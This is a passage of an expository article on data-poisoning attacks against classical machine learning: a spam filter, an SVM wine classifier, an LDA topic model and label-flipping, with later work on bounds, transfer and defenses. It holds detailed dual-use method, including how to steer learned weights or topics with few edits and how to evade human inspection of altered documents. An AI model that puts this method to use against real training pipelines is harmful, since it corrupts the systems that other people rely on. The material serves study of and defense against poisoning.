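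Some of these edits may also be impossible. Mei and Zhu let the features take any real values, so the frequency of "credit" could go below zero in spam that never contained the word. The projection step could prevent this by resetting negative frequencies to zero. It is harder to account for the fact that words can only be added or removed whole. Adding "credit" once to a 200-word email raises its frequency by about half a percentage point, so an attacker can't change it by only 0.05 points. The derivative exists only for continuous changes, and Mei and Zhu leave attacks on discrete data, such as labels, to future work.

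An attacker who knows λ in advance but assumes it is fixed would misjudge the learner's final weights if the learner retuned λ on the poisoned data. Mei and Zhu chose λ by cross-validation, which tests several values on held-out data, and then kept it fixed. Costa and colleagues describe experiments by Carnerero-Cano and co-authors in which the learner did retune λ. It chose a larger λ as the number of poisoned examples grew, and the larger λ pushed its weights towards zero.

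Mei and Zhu call the goal of the attack fictitious. Reaching it might not help a spammer much, because a message that the filter caught because of "credit" may contain other words that mark it as spam. The experiment measures the distance between the learned weights and the target, not how much more spam gets through.

Results from a single data set are also weak evidence about other learners of the same kind. Costa and colleagues attacked logistic regression on eight data sets, with an attacker who adds examples to make the model do badly in general. They trained each model on 30% of the data and scaled all features to between 0 and 1. The Spambase training set had 1,380 emails, and adding 69 poisoned ones, or 5%, lowered accuracy on unseen emails by 26 percentage points. The same proportion of poisoned data lowered accuracy by 13 points on a data set of banknotes and by only 1.4 points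 on one of breast biopsies. Costa and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the differences, such as how confidently the clean model classifies, but did not test them.

### How good are the attacks that the search finds?

Because the problem is not convex, Mei and Zhu's search shows only that an effort of 232 is enough, and an attack that takes less effort may exist. Ruling that out would require a proven limit on what any attack could achieve.

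Costa and colleagues tried to compute such limits for their own version of the problem, in which the attacker maximises the loss on the clean training data with a fixed number of added examples. They rewrote the learner's stationarity equation to remove as much of the non-convexity as possible. For each example, they introduced a new variable α between 0 and 1, which should equal the probability of the wrong label. With t standing for the score w·x + b when the label is negative, and for minus the score when it is positive, the expression

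log(1 + e^t) + α log α + (1 − α) log(1 − α) − αt

is never negative, and is zero only when α has the correct value. A single convex constraint, which keeps the sum of these expressions from exceeding zero, therefore forces every α to be correct. After a further change of variables, the only non-convex parts left are products of two unknowns. A solver can bound these products over a range of values, split the range and repeat, gradually lowering the ceiling on the attacker's success.

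A local search from five starting points found damaging attacks quickly. It took less than a second on average for seven of the data sets, and between 8 and 68 seconds for Spambase. Proving that an attack was the best possible was much harder. Costa and colleagues ran a global solver 128 times, for an hour each time, without certifying an optimum.

On Spambase with 5% poisoned data, the best attack found gave a clean-data loss of 913, and the ceiling was 967. Costa and colleagues fixed the labels of the 69 added emails in advance, 35 as legitimate and 34 as spam, and let the attacker choose only the features. Up to the solver's numerical tolerance, no attack with those labels can raise the loss more than 6% above 913. The ceiling also holds for an attacker limited to feature values that real emails could have, since the calculation allows those values and many others. It does not cover other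 labels, such as when a spammer's added emails are all labeled spam. For the biopsies with 10% poisoned data, the ceiling was 71.5% above the best attack found, so a much stronger attack may exist, or the ceiling may be too high.

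## Making alcohol the mark of good wine: a support vector machine

The attack on the spam filter relied on a loss with a slope at every point. The loss of a support vector machine has a corner where the slope jumps, but Mei and Zhu attacked it too. Their data describe 1,600 wines, each with 11 numerical features and a quality score. The attacker wants to produce a model in which alcohol is the only feature associated with quality.

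### A loss with a corner

A support vector machine (SVM) gives an example the score w·x + b and predicts the label from the score's sign. Its hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)).

If the product y(w·x + b) is above 1, the example is outside the margin and its hinge loss is zero. If the product is exactly 1, the example is on the margin. If it is below 1, as it is for every misclassified example, the example is inside the margin and the loss grows linearly as the product falls. The learner minimises the total hinge loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖².

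The KKT conditions cope with the corner by giving each example a multiplier a_i between 0 and 1. At the optimum,

λw = Σ a_i y_i x_i and Σ a_i y_i = 0.

These are the equations for logistic regression with the multiplier a_i in place of p_i, the probability of the wrong label. In logistic regression, p_i changes smoothly and never reaches zero, so every email affected the spam filter. In the support vector machine, a_i is 1 for examples inside the margin and 0 for examples outside it, and can be between 0 and 1 only for examples on the margin. Examples with a positive a_i are called support vectors, and they alone determine the weights.

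Moving an example that is outside the margin therefore doesn't change the model until the example reaches the margin. A search that follows the gradient won't move such an example, even if moving it across the margin would be the best use of the attacker's effort.

### Testing the derivative

To find how the weights change with the data, Mei and Zhu treat the multipliers as constants. The learned weights are then a linear function of the features. Changing feature j of example i changes w_j at the rate a_i y_i / λ and does not affect the other weights.

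A small case with one feature, no bias, λ = 1 and two examples labelled +1 shows where this works. The first example stays at 0.5 and the second moves.

| Position of second example | Place | Its multiplier | Learned weight | True derivative | Derivative with fixed multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | inside the margin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | on the margin | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | on the margin | 0.11 | 0.67 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
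| 3 | outside the margin | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The formula is right when the second example is inside or outside the margin, but it has the wrong sign when the example is on the margin. In that case, the learner uses a weight of 1/x, which is just enough to give the example a score of 1. As the example moves outwards, its multiplier and the weight both fall. An attacker who relied on the formula to increase the weight would therefore move the example outwards instead of inwards.

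The formula can also fail for examples inside the margin. With the second example at 1, moving the first from 0.5 to 0.6 leaves the weight at 1, because the second example's multiplier drops from 0.5 to 0.4. The formula gives an increase of 0.1.

The missing term is the shift in the multipliers of the examples on the margin:

λ × (change in w) = Σ a_i y_i × (change in x_i) + Σ over the margin of (change in a_s) × y_s x_s.

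Two requirements determine these shifts. Every margin example must stay on the margin, and the multipliers must still satisfy Σ a_i y_i = 0. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov solved these equations for their own attack in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, three years before the wine experiment. The solution holds only while no example moves between the three groups.

Twelve examples on the margin are normally enough to completely fix the weights of an SVM with 11 features and a bias. A small change to any other wine then has no effect on the weights.

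The attack can still work with the simpler formula. If the attacker moves only examples inside the margin, the true change in the weights is the part of the predicted change that keeps the examples on the margin in place. A small step towards the target may then fall short or achieve nothing, but it won't lead away from it. The sign is wrong only for examples on the margin, which are usually few in a large data set. As with the spam filter, the attacker measures the risk on the retrained weights.

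### The claim that the attack is convex

Mei and Zhu stated that this attack problem is convex, which would mean that a downhill search cannot stop at an inferior attack. They made this claim for the same setting as the spam attack, with the same measures of risk and effort and an attacker who may change any feature but no labels. They referred to their longer version, issued as a technical report in November 2014, for the proof.

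The claim is wrong. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) report in a footnote to *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that Mei and Zhu told them so. The two-example case disproves it. Suppose the target weight is 1. Placing the second example at either 0.5 or 1 gives this weight, so the risk is zero at both positions. At 0.78, between them, the weight is 1.28 and the risk is about 0.04. A convex function cannot rise between two of its lowest points, so the risk is not convex, and adding a small enough effort term does not make it convex.

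The claim of convexity would be true if the multipliers were constant, which is the assumption used to simplify the derivative. The weights would then be linear in the data and the attacker would be minimising a sum of squares, but the multipliers actually change as the data change.

### The wine experiment

Mei and Zhu rescaled every feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and split the wines into good and bad at a quality score of 5. They also relabelled each wine by whether its alcohol was above or below average, trained an SVM on the new labels and used its weights as the attack's target. Alcohol has a much larger positive weight in the target than any other feature.

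Unlike the spam target, the wine target came from changing labels, which the attacker is not allowed to do. Its construction therefore did not guarantee that the attacker could reach it by changing features alone.

With λ = 1 and η = 0.1, the search soon brought the risk to zero, at an effort of 370. As a baseline, Mei and Zhu used a "naive" attack that moves each wine the shortest distance to a point where the target model has no hinge loss on it. This also brought the risk to zero, but took an effort of 515, so the optimised attack needed 28% less.

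The naive attack does more than necessary because it makes the target model fit every wine perfectly. The learner will return the target as soon as the weighted sum of the support vectors equals λw*, which can happen even if the target misclassifies many wines. Deleting "credit" from every email was wasteful for a similar reason.

The optimised attack changed the alcohol feature so that it appeared to correlate strongly with the quality label. It raised alcohol in good wines so drastically that Mei and Zhu thought an analyst who knew where to look might notice. The formula with fixed multipliers explains the pattern. For wine i, the derivative of the risk is a_i y_i (w − w*) / λ. A step against this derivative moves all the good wines that lie inside the margin in the direction of w* − w, and the bad ones in the opposite direction. If the target differs from the current weights mainly on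 alcohol, the step mainly raises alcohol in good wines and lowers it in bad ones.

The size of the changes is harder to determine because the effort figures are ambiguous in the same way as in the spam experiment. If the figure of 370 follows the paper's formula, including the weight of 0.1, the squared changes add up to 7,400 and a typical wine moved by about 2.2 standard deviations, which would be crude tampering. If it is a sum of absolute changes, as the spam figures seem to be, the average wine moved by only 0.23 standard deviations.

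### Adding one bad example instead

The attacker in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* adds one example, with a label chosen in advance, to make the SVM commit as many mistakes as possible. The attacker has no target model and does not change the existing data. The attacker starts with a copy of a real example, flips its label, and moves the copy in small steps that increase the hinge loss on a separate validation set, retraining the SVM after each step.

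The steps have to be tiny because the derivative is valid only while the three groups of examples stay the same. If the added example ends up outside the margin, its multiplier is zero and the search stops. With a linear SVM, the loss can keep growing as the example moves away, so Biggio, Nelson and Laskov limited how far the example could move.

They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, one added image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping the label of a random image did much less damage. The search gradually made the added image resemble the digit on its false label. For example, the bottom of a 7 straightened until it looked more like a 1.

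One image in a hundred is a small intrusion, but the result can't be compared with the wine attack's effort of 370, because the digit attacker needs only a bad model and the wine attacker has to get 11 weights right. The digit attacker also needs control of a label. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov acknowledge that this may be unrealistic where trusted people assign the labels, as when users mark their own mail as spam. To add more than one example, they optimised them one after another and left open how to optimise many at once, whereas Mei and Zhu's gradient changes all the wines together.

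### Getting stuck, and fixing the target first

Both attacks follow the gradient from their starting point, which later researchers found to be a weakness. Steinhardt and colleagues ran a gradient attack against an SVM whose owner removes outliers before training. It did clearly worse than their own method and seemed to get stuck in local optima. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, likewise found that gradient attacks sometimes stop at poor solutions even when the learner's loss is convex. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, credit Mei and Zhu with introducing the target model into poisoning, but say that Mei and Zhu's method suffers from bad local optima.

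The evidence against the wine attack is indirect. Steinhardt et al. and Koh et al. ran gradient attacks that add examples to raise the victim's loss, rather than to steer the victim towards a target. Suya et al. did not test Mei and Zhu's method, partly because no public code existed. On the wine data, the search reached a risk of zero, so it did not get stuck far from the target, but it may still have settled on an attack that takes more effort than necessary.

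One answer is to choose the model first and hold it fixed while looking for the poison. A gradient attack is difficult because every change to the data changes the weights, which in turn change the pull of every example. If the weights are fixed at w*, the pull of the clean data is a known vector. The added examples only have to supply the rest:

Σ over added examples of a_i y_i x_i = λw* − Σ over clean examples of a_i y_i x_i.

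With the hinge loss, every added example inside the target's margin contributes exactly y_i x_i. The equation is therefore linear in the positions of these examples, and minimising the squared gap between its two sides is a convex problem. Koh and colleagues prove that the attacker needs only two distinct examples, one for each label, repeated as often as necessary. This holds for SVMs and logistic regression if the allowed examples of each class form a convex set. The attacker tries different splits of the added examples between the two labels and solves a convex problem for each.

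An attacker who only wants errors has no w* to start from, so Koh and colleagues construct one, called decoy parameters. They take test examples on which the clean model already does badly, flip their labels, add several copies to the clean data and train on the result. The decoy tends to make many errors on the test data without fitting the clean data much worse, which makes it easier to reach. Each decoy takes little time to try, so the attacker can try many and keep the best.

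They compared the methods on 4,137 Enron emails, adding 3% poisoned data. The gradient attack took 286 minutes to raise the SVM's error from 3% to 17%. The attack with decoys took 27 seconds, without the graphics processor that the gradient attack used. It also reached a higher final error, 22.6% against the gradient attack's 18.3%. The decoy attack improved speed much more than damage, so getting stuck may have hindered the gradient attack less than its slow calculations.

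The advantage depends on the hinge loss. In logistic regression, an added example pulls with strength p_i, which depends on its position even when the weights are fixed, so the problem is no longer convex. Suya and colleagues saw the effect in a data set of 15,682 people labelled by income, where the attacker wanted the learner to classify a group of low earners as high earners. When the learner used logistic regression, the method of Koh and colleagues left 95.8% of one such group correctly classified after 1,630 added examples.

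Suya and colleagues' own attack, which left 0.5%, also starts from a fixed target but adds examples one at a time. Each round, it retrains the learner and adds the example whose loss under the current model most exceeds its loss under the target. They prove that the learned model approaches any target that training can reach, provided the loss is convex and the regulariser is suitable. They also give a lower bound on the number of additions needed. Against SVMs, the two methods were about equally effective at raising the overall error on images.

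Unlike these methods, which add examples, the wine attacker edits existing ones. Fixing the weights helps here too, but the attacker must still choose a multiplier for each of the 1,600 wines. Each multiplier determines whether its wine must end up inside, on or outside the target's margin. With both the weights and the multipliers fixed, finding the smallest edits is a convex problem.

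## Changing what a topic model reports

Mei and Zhu's next case is an attack on latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which uses no labels because it has nothing to predict. LDA sorts the words of a document collection into topics, and people use it to find out what a large collection is about. If people base decisions on these topics, especially decisions involving money, someone has a reason to tamper with the collection. Mei and Zhu asked how an attacker could make LDA produce the topics the attacker wants its user to see, with the fewest changes to the collection.

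### Topics as lists of words

A topic in LDA is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. A legislation topic might give 3% to "bill", 2% to "vote" and almost nothing to "goalkeeper". Nobody names the topics in advance, so the user usually works out what each one is about from its most probable words, often the top ten. Each document is a mixture of topics, so a speech might be 70% legislation and 30% drugs.

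LDA models each document as the output of a random process. For each position in the text, the process picks a topic according to the document's mixture of topics, then picks a word from that topic. The mixtures and the topics are random draws from Dirichlet distributions, which generate lists of shares that add up to 1. Two settings, α and β, control these draws. A small α favours documents with few topics, and a small β favours topics dominated by a few words.

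Word order does not affect this process, so the training set is a table of word counts. Let x_dv be the number of times word v occurs in document d. Each occurrence is a token.

### Fitting the topics

Learning means running the process backwards, from the counts to the topics and mixtures that probably produced them. The exact calculation is intractable. Variational inference, a common substitute, looks for the closest match to the true answer within a simpler family of distributions. Three sets of numbers describe a member of this family:

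- r_dvk is the part of each token of word v in document d that the fit credits to topic k. These parts add up to 1 across the topics.
- g_dk is the number of tokens in document d that the fit credits to topic k, plus α.
- h_kv is the number of tokens of word v in the whole collection that the fit credits to topic k, plus β.

At the best match, the slope of the mismatch is zero in all three directions, which gives three sets of stationarity equations:

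g_dk = α + Σ x_dv r_dvk, summing over words

h_kv = β + Σ x_dv r_dvk, summing over documents

r_dvk ∝ exp(ψ(g_dk) + ψ(h_kv) − ψ(H_k))

H_k is the sum of h_kv over the vocabulary, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for inputs well above 1. The third equation therefore credits a token to a topic roughly in proportion to the product of how much the document uses the topic and the word's share of the topic. The software cycles through the three sets until the values converge. The probability of word v in topic k is then h_kv / H_k.

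### A learner with more than one possible answer

The spam filter's objective had a single lowest point, but LDA's objective is not convex, as *An end-to-end Differentially Private Latent Dirichlet Allocation* points out. Swapping two topics in a fit gives another fit that is equally good, because the order of the topics is arbitrary. Halfway between the two fits, both topics are the same, and two identical topics usually describe a collection worse than two different ones. This worse midpoint rules out convexity, as it did for the attack on the support vector machine.

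If two fits differ only in the order of their topics, an attacker can match the topics by their words. Fits that differ in substance are a more serious problem, because training stops at whichever local optimum it reaches from its starting point. Every local optimum satisfies the stationarity equations, so an attacker who solves them cannot be sure that the victim's training will end at the same optimum. The implicit-function derivative from the spam attack still describes how one optimum moves when the counts change slightly, but it cannot predict a jump to another.

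Some ways of fitting LDA, such as spectral methods, do not have to search a non-convex surface. Spectral methods match certain statistics of the collection by decomposing a tensor, an array with more than two dimensions. An attack on such a learner would need different equations.

Word counts add another difficulty because they must be whole numbers. A document can contain "marijuana" once or twice, but not 1.3 times. The spam attack let word frequencies take any value, but an attack on LDA has to produce a collection of documents that somebody could write.

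### Computing the attack

The attacker starts from target topics, such as the clean topics with one word's probability raised and the others lowered slightly so that the probabilities still sum to one. The attacker risk measures how far the learned topics are from these targets. Mei and Zhu limit both the total change in the word counts and the change in any single document, rather than penalizing effort. No count can fall below zero, so the attacker can remove only words that a document already contains.

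The method allows fractional counts during the search. The stationarity equations use the counts only as multipliers, so they work as well with 1.3 tokens as with 1. The attacker can then use projected gradient descent, as for the spam filter.

The difficult part is computing the derivative, because LDA has far more unknowns than the spam filter, for which the attacker had to solve 57 equations in each round. *EvaLDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used a training set of 1,571 Associated Press stories with a vocabulary of 10,473 words and fitted 75 topics. A variational fit of that size has 785,475 values of h alone. The part of the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives) that relates these values to one another would have about 617 billion entries, and g and r would add more.

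Mei and Zhu replace this calculation with a cheap approximation that keeps the direct effect of a count and treats the credits r as fixed. One more token of word v in document d then raises h_kv by r_dvk, and raises the word's probability in topic k by

r_dvk × (1 − φ_kv) / H_k,

where φ_kv is its current probability. The other words in the topic lose probability in proportion to their shares. None of this requires solving a system of equations, because the fit has already produced every number in the formula.

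The attack on the support vector machine used a similar shortcut when it held the multipliers constant. In LDA, the shortcut leaves out a feedback effect. As a word gains probability in a topic, the third equation credits more of the word's other tokens to that topic. In documents where the target topic dominates, this adds to the direct effect, so the approximation underestimates the total effect but has the right sign. In a document dominated by another topic, most of the new token raises the word's probability in that other topic instead, and the true effect on the target topic can be negative. Refitting after each step corrects the credits before the next.

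The last step is to round the counts to whole words, which could undo the attack. If the search added 0.3 tokens to each of 1,000 documents, rounding to the nearest whole number would remove all of these additions. A limit on the sum of absolute changes makes this less likely. When the search exceeds that limit, bringing it back within the limit shrinks all the changes and sets the smallest to zero. This concentrates the attack where it is most effective, just as the lake attacker who minimised the total change altered a single year. The limit per document prevents the attacker from putting all the words into a few documents. Only fitting the model to the rounded counts can show whether the attack still works.

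### "Marijuana" and "Iraq"

Mei and Zhu tested the attack on three corpora, including transcripts of US congressional debates. In one attack, they moved "marijuana" into the top ten words of a legislation topic by adding about 350 tokens across 320 documents. The typical altered document gained a single word. The added tokens amounted to 0.08% of the corpus, so the corpus must have had roughly 440,000 tokens.

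Another attack demoted "Iraq" by removing about 170 tokens from 150 documents, again slightly more than one per document. Ten years later, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that almost all the literature on poisoning dealt with inserting or substituting content, and called deletion understudied.

These numbers are small partly because people read a topic as an ordered list of its ten most probable words. The attacker just needs "marijuana" to overtake the tenth word, which may have a probability of only about one percent, and can leave the topic's main subject unchanged. A reader who sees the list cannot tell that the last word got there by a narrow margin.

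As with the spam filter, neither number is proven to be the minimum. With the topic model, the victim's training, as well as the attacker's search, can end at a suboptimal solution.

### Why the choice of documents matters

The optimised attack did better than a baseline that made changes at random. It favoured documents already heavy in the target topic, because a new token helps the attacker only to the extent that LDA attributes it to that topic. This extent, the factor r_dvk, depends on the rest of the document.

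Suppose a document contains only two topics, drugs and legislation, and "marijuana" makes up 2% of the drugs topic and 0.01% of the legislation topic. The rule that multiplies the document's use of each topic by the word's share of that topic gives the following credits.

| Legislation's share of the document | Credit to legislation when the word is 0.01% of that topic | Credit to legislation when the word is 1% of that topic |
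|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 33% |
| 95% | 9% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 83% | 99.8% |

(The rule is only approximate. For counts below about 1, the digamma function is far below the logarithm, and the split between topics becomes even more uneven.)

The attacker's search uses the values in the middle column at the start. By these values, a token in an evenly mixed document looks about 170 times less useful than one in a document almost entirely about legislation, so the search picks tokens in the legislation document.

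The last column better indicates how many tokens the whole attack needs, because once the attack has succeeded, the higher credit applies to every token of the word. An attacker who wants "marijuana" to reach 1% of the legislation topic needs about three tokens in evenly mixed documents for each one in the purest documents. The true ratio would be higher, because the part credited to drugs also makes the word more typical of that topic. Choosing the right documents still greatly reduces the number of tokens needed, but much less than the first step suggests.

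Removing words works by the same rule. Deleting a token of "Iraq" lowers the word's count in a topic by the fraction of the token that LDA had assigned to that topic, so the best tokens to delete are in documents where the topic dominates.

### Making the changes readable

A table of word counts doesn't show where in the text an extra word goes. The attacker still has to insert "marijuana" into a speech about procedure, or delete "Iraq" from a sentence that needs it. Mei and Zhu therefore also tried versions of the attack that respect parts of speech, to keep the text closer to grammatical English, and versions that work with whole sentences.

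Whole sentences read better but give the attacker less control, because each sentence contains other words that also change the counts. Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues (2023) met the same problem in *No more Reviewer #2* when they altered scientific papers to mislead an LDA model. Adding a reference to a paper's bibliography also added authors' names and words from the title. These side effects sometimes helped the attack but were hard to predict.

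The EvaLDA experiments suggest how much requiring natural wording can weaken an attack. Zhou and colleagues swapped 1% of a document's words to raise the rank of a chosen topic, originally tenth in the document's mixture. The topic rose by 2.6 places on average when the replacements were close in meaning according to a numerical model of word similarity, but by only 0.5 when they were limited to dictionary synonyms.

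Changing a few words can still have a large effect on a short text. In a 111-word news story about a murder trial, Zhou and colleagues changed "testimony" to "conviction" and "judge" to "prosecutor". The chosen topic rose from tenth place to fourth, and its share of the story rose from 2% to 13%.

These later attacks alter one document before a trained LDA model analyses it, so the topics stay the same and only that document's mixture of them changes. Zhou and colleagues proved that their version of the problem is NP-hard. They considered poisoning more difficult in practice because it needs edit access to the entire training corpus. An attacker who wants a free choice of documents does need that access, but the "marijuana" attack changed only 320 documents, so an attacker who controlled a few hundred suitable ones could add the words only to those. *Membership Inference Attacks and Privacy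 in Topic Modeling* (2024) studies a different kind of attack, which tries to determine whether a particular document was in LDA's training set.

### Does the attacker need to know how the victim fits the model?

Mei and Zhu computed their attack against a learner that fits LDA by variational inference. The attack also worked when they gave the poisoned corpus to a learner that uses Gibbs sampling.

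Gibbs sampling assigns every token to a single topic, then repeatedly goes through the collection and draws a new topic for each token at random. The chance of drawing a topic depends on how many of the document's other tokens have that topic and how common the word is in that topic. After many rounds, the software estimates the topics from the assignments.

The rule for r makes the result less surprising, because both methods fit the same statistical model and use the same two factors to assign a token to a topic. A word that appears repeatedly in documents about legislation will become more probable in the legislation topic under either method. The attack exploited this property of LDA more than any detail of the variational software.

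*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer* helps make this more precise, although it studies classifiers. When an attacker computes small changes against a substitute model and uses them against the real one, the share of the damage that carries over is, to a first approximation, the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the attacker's objective under the two models. The paper also finds that attacks transfer less well when the substitute's loss varies a lot from one training sample to another. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, adds that attacks transfer better when the substitute is about as complex as the real model.

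The choice between variational inference and Gibbs sampling probably matters little for an attack on LDA, since both should favour similar changes to the corpus. Variation between fits is a bigger problem. Eisenhofer and colleagues found that LDA models fitted to the same corpus differed from one another about as much as models fitted to different corpora, so a change made to suit one fit was unlikely to work on another.

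To measure the effect of this uncertainty, they simulated a security conference with 165 reviewers, where software based on LDA assigns each submission to the reviewers whose own papers are most similar. An attacker with full access to the fitted model could get a chosen reviewer by changing a median of 704 words, in papers that averaged 7,649. An attacker without access had to fit substitute models. Preparing the paper against eight substitutes at once, instead of one, made success more likely but raised the median number of changed words from 1,990 to 7,556. These last two medians also include attacks that rejected or swapped reviewers.

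Knowing the exact training data hardly mattered. With eight substitutes, the attack succeeded 78.0% of the time when the attacker had the victim's whole corpus and 82.8% when the attacker's corpus shared no papers with the victim's. Fits already varied so much that an attack that worked despite this variation could also work despite a change of corpus.

The poisoner has one advantage over a paper's author. Whatever method the victim uses, the model will be fitted to the poisoner's altered documents, while the author can only hope that the finished model resembles the substitutes. But the Gibbs test doesn't show that the attacker needs little knowledge, because it changed the fitting method while the attacker still computed the document changes from the victim's own corpus. An attacker who could see only part of the collection would have to guess which documents LDA would place in the legislation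 topic. That may not be hard for speeches about bills and votes, but the test doesn't measure it.

### Inspecting the documents that matter most

Mei and Zhu suggest that human analysts inspect documents heavy in one topic, because the best attacks concentrate on them. This narrows the search and follows the same reasoning as their advice to examine extreme items in regression data.

It is much less clear what the analysts should look for. A typical altered speech in the "marijuana" attack has one extra word, and a single mention of marijuana in Congress is not suspicious. The "Iraq" attack gives them no word to look for. In a study by Eisenhofer and colleagues, 21 security researchers did badly on a similar task. Each reviewed one paper, drawn from 12 manipulated papers and 9 originals, and then judged whether it had been manipulated. They flagged one of the manipulated papers and two of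 the originals, although the manipulated papers had misspellings, odd synonyms and machine-written text.

An attacker who expects the inspection can also avoid the purest documents. In the example with two topics, using documents that are 95% legislation instead of 99.9% raises the number of tokens needed by only about a tenth. A defender would have to inspect well beyond the most extreme documents to force the attacker to use many more tokens.

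Refitting the model by another method does not solve the problem either, because the Gibbs test shows that the same poisoned corpus can mislead both methods. Comparing the text with a trusted copy is more promising, as it was for the lake records. Congressional debates have an official record, and a word-by-word comparison would expose deletions as easily as additions, but many collections have no such copy.

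## Choosing which labels to flip, and flipping them back

The attackers of the spam filter, the wine classifier and the topic model all searched in small steps, even when they later had to round the result to whole words. A binary label such as "benign" or "malignant" has no values in between, so an attacker who can change only labels has no derivative to follow. Trying every combination is infeasible, because 699 such labels can be set in about 10²¹⁰ ways.

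Categorical features cause the same difficulty. In *Manipulating Predictions over Discrete Inputs in Machine Teaching*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2024) use gradients only to shortlist such features, then score the possible changes to them. Mei and Zhu found a simpler method for labels.

### The gain and cost of a flip

In *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu judge each flip by its effect on the target model instead of the learned one. The gain of a flip is the amount by which it lowers the target's loss:

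gain of flipping example i = ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ*) − ℓ(xᵢ, −yᵢ, θ*).

Suppose the target is a logistic regression model that gives a score of 3 to an example labelled −1. The loss is 3.05 before the flip and 0.05 after it, so the gain is 3. For this learner, the gain equals the size of the score when the score and the original label have opposite signs, and minus that size when they have the same sign. The largest gains therefore come from flipping labels whose sign is opposite to that of a large score.

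Each flip also has a cost, which is its share of the attacker's effort. If costs simply add up and the attacker has a fixed budget, the problem is to

maximise the total gain of the flipped labels, subject to their total cost staying within the budget.

This is the knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. It does not depend on the learner's training, so it is no longer bilevel, and the method works even for non-convex losses.

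### The greedy guarantee

The knapsack problem is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm gives a good approximation. It repeatedly picks the flip with the highest gain per unit of cost. Mei and Zhu take their guarantee for this algorithm from the theory of submodular functions, which assign a number to every set of items and have diminishing returns. An item adds at least as much to a small set as it would to a larger set that contains the small one. In symbols, for any sets A and B,

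f(A ∪ B) + f(A ∩ B) ≤ f(A) + f(B).

Each flip adds the same amount whatever else the attacker has flipped, so the total gain of a set of flips satisfies the submodular inequality with equality. For submodular functions that never decrease as the set grows, the greedy algorithm reaches at least 1 − 1/√e, or about 0.39, of the best value possible within the budget. Mei and Zhu discard flips with a negative gain so that the total gain never decreases as flips are added.

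The guarantee requires comparing the greedy selection with the best single flip and keeping the better of the two, a step that their description leaves out. Suppose the budget is 10, one flip has a gain of 2 and a cost of 1, and another has a gain of 10 and a cost of 10. Without the comparison, the greedy rule picks the first flip, has too little budget left for the second, and ends with a fifth of the best total gain.

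When every flip costs only a small fraction of the budget, the greedy total is much closer to the best possible total than 0.39 of it. If no flip costs more than 10 and the budget is 700, the attacker has spent at least 690 by the time a flip no longer fits. Each flip made so far has a ratio of gain to cost at least as high as any that remain, so the greedy total is at least 690/700 of the best, or about 98.6%.

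### Does the learner reach the target?

All of this concerns the total gain, which measures how well the target fits the flipped labels. Training may still produce a different model, and Mei and Zhu concede in a footnote that their objective is "merely an encouragement" toward the target.

A small example shows how the two can differ. A logistic regression model has one feature, no bias and λ = 1, and its ten training examples all have x = 1 and the label +1. The attacker wants a weight of −0.4, so every flip has a gain of 0.4.

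| Labels flipped | Total gain | Learned weight | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.63 | 2.03 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 2.4 | −0.29 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 2.8 | −0.58 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 4.0 | −1.63 | 1.23 |

Six flips bring the learner closest to the target. The total gain keeps rising after that, so an attacker with a large enough budget flips all ten labels and overshoots. The attacker can avoid this by retraining the learner after each flip and stopping when the learned weight is closest to the target.

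Mei and Zhu tested the attack on the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data set, which has 699 cases, each with 9 numerical features and labeled benign or malignant. In the clean models, the feature "normal nucleoli" has a positive weight, so high values point to a benign case. The attacker wants to reverse the sign of that weight and leave the other weights unchanged. Mei and Zhu drew the cost of each flip at random between 1 and 10 and set the budget at 700. At the average cost of 5.5, this allows about 127 flips, or 18% of the labels, which gives the attacker a lot of freedom.

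Mei and Zhu compared the greedy attack with two baselines, one that flips labels at random and one that picks at random among flips with a positive gain. Against both logistic regression and a support vector machine, the greedy attack raised the total gain much faster than either baseline. Random flipping lowered it, because flipping a label that the target agrees with has a negative gain. When they retrained the learners, the weight on "normal nucleoli" approached its target much faster under the greedy attack, and no other weight changed sign or moved by more than 0.2. The method encourages this result but does not guarantee it.

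Both baselines are weak. Mei and Zhu wrote that they knew of no earlier work on flipping labels, but their reference list includes a 2012 paper by Xiao and co-authors on label flips against support vector machines. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) also mentions a 2011 attack by Biggio and co-authors. The experiment doesn't show whether the greedy attack does better than these earlier heuristics.

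Mei and Zhu also used the greedy method to add falsely labelled examples to the training data of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new item the label of the most similar training example. Here the returns from adding examples do diminish, because similar additions mislead the classifier about many of the same items.

### How few flips change one prediction?

Some attackers care about only one decision. A loan applicant, for example, may want the bank's model to approve their application. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) ask how few training labels such an attacker has to change. They assume the attacker knows that the victim will use a linear classifier, but not how the victim will train it.

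They therefore define the number without reference to training, as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every relabelled example and gives the chosen example the wanted label. This equals the fewest training errors, counted on the original labels, that a linear classifier can make while giving the chosen example that label.

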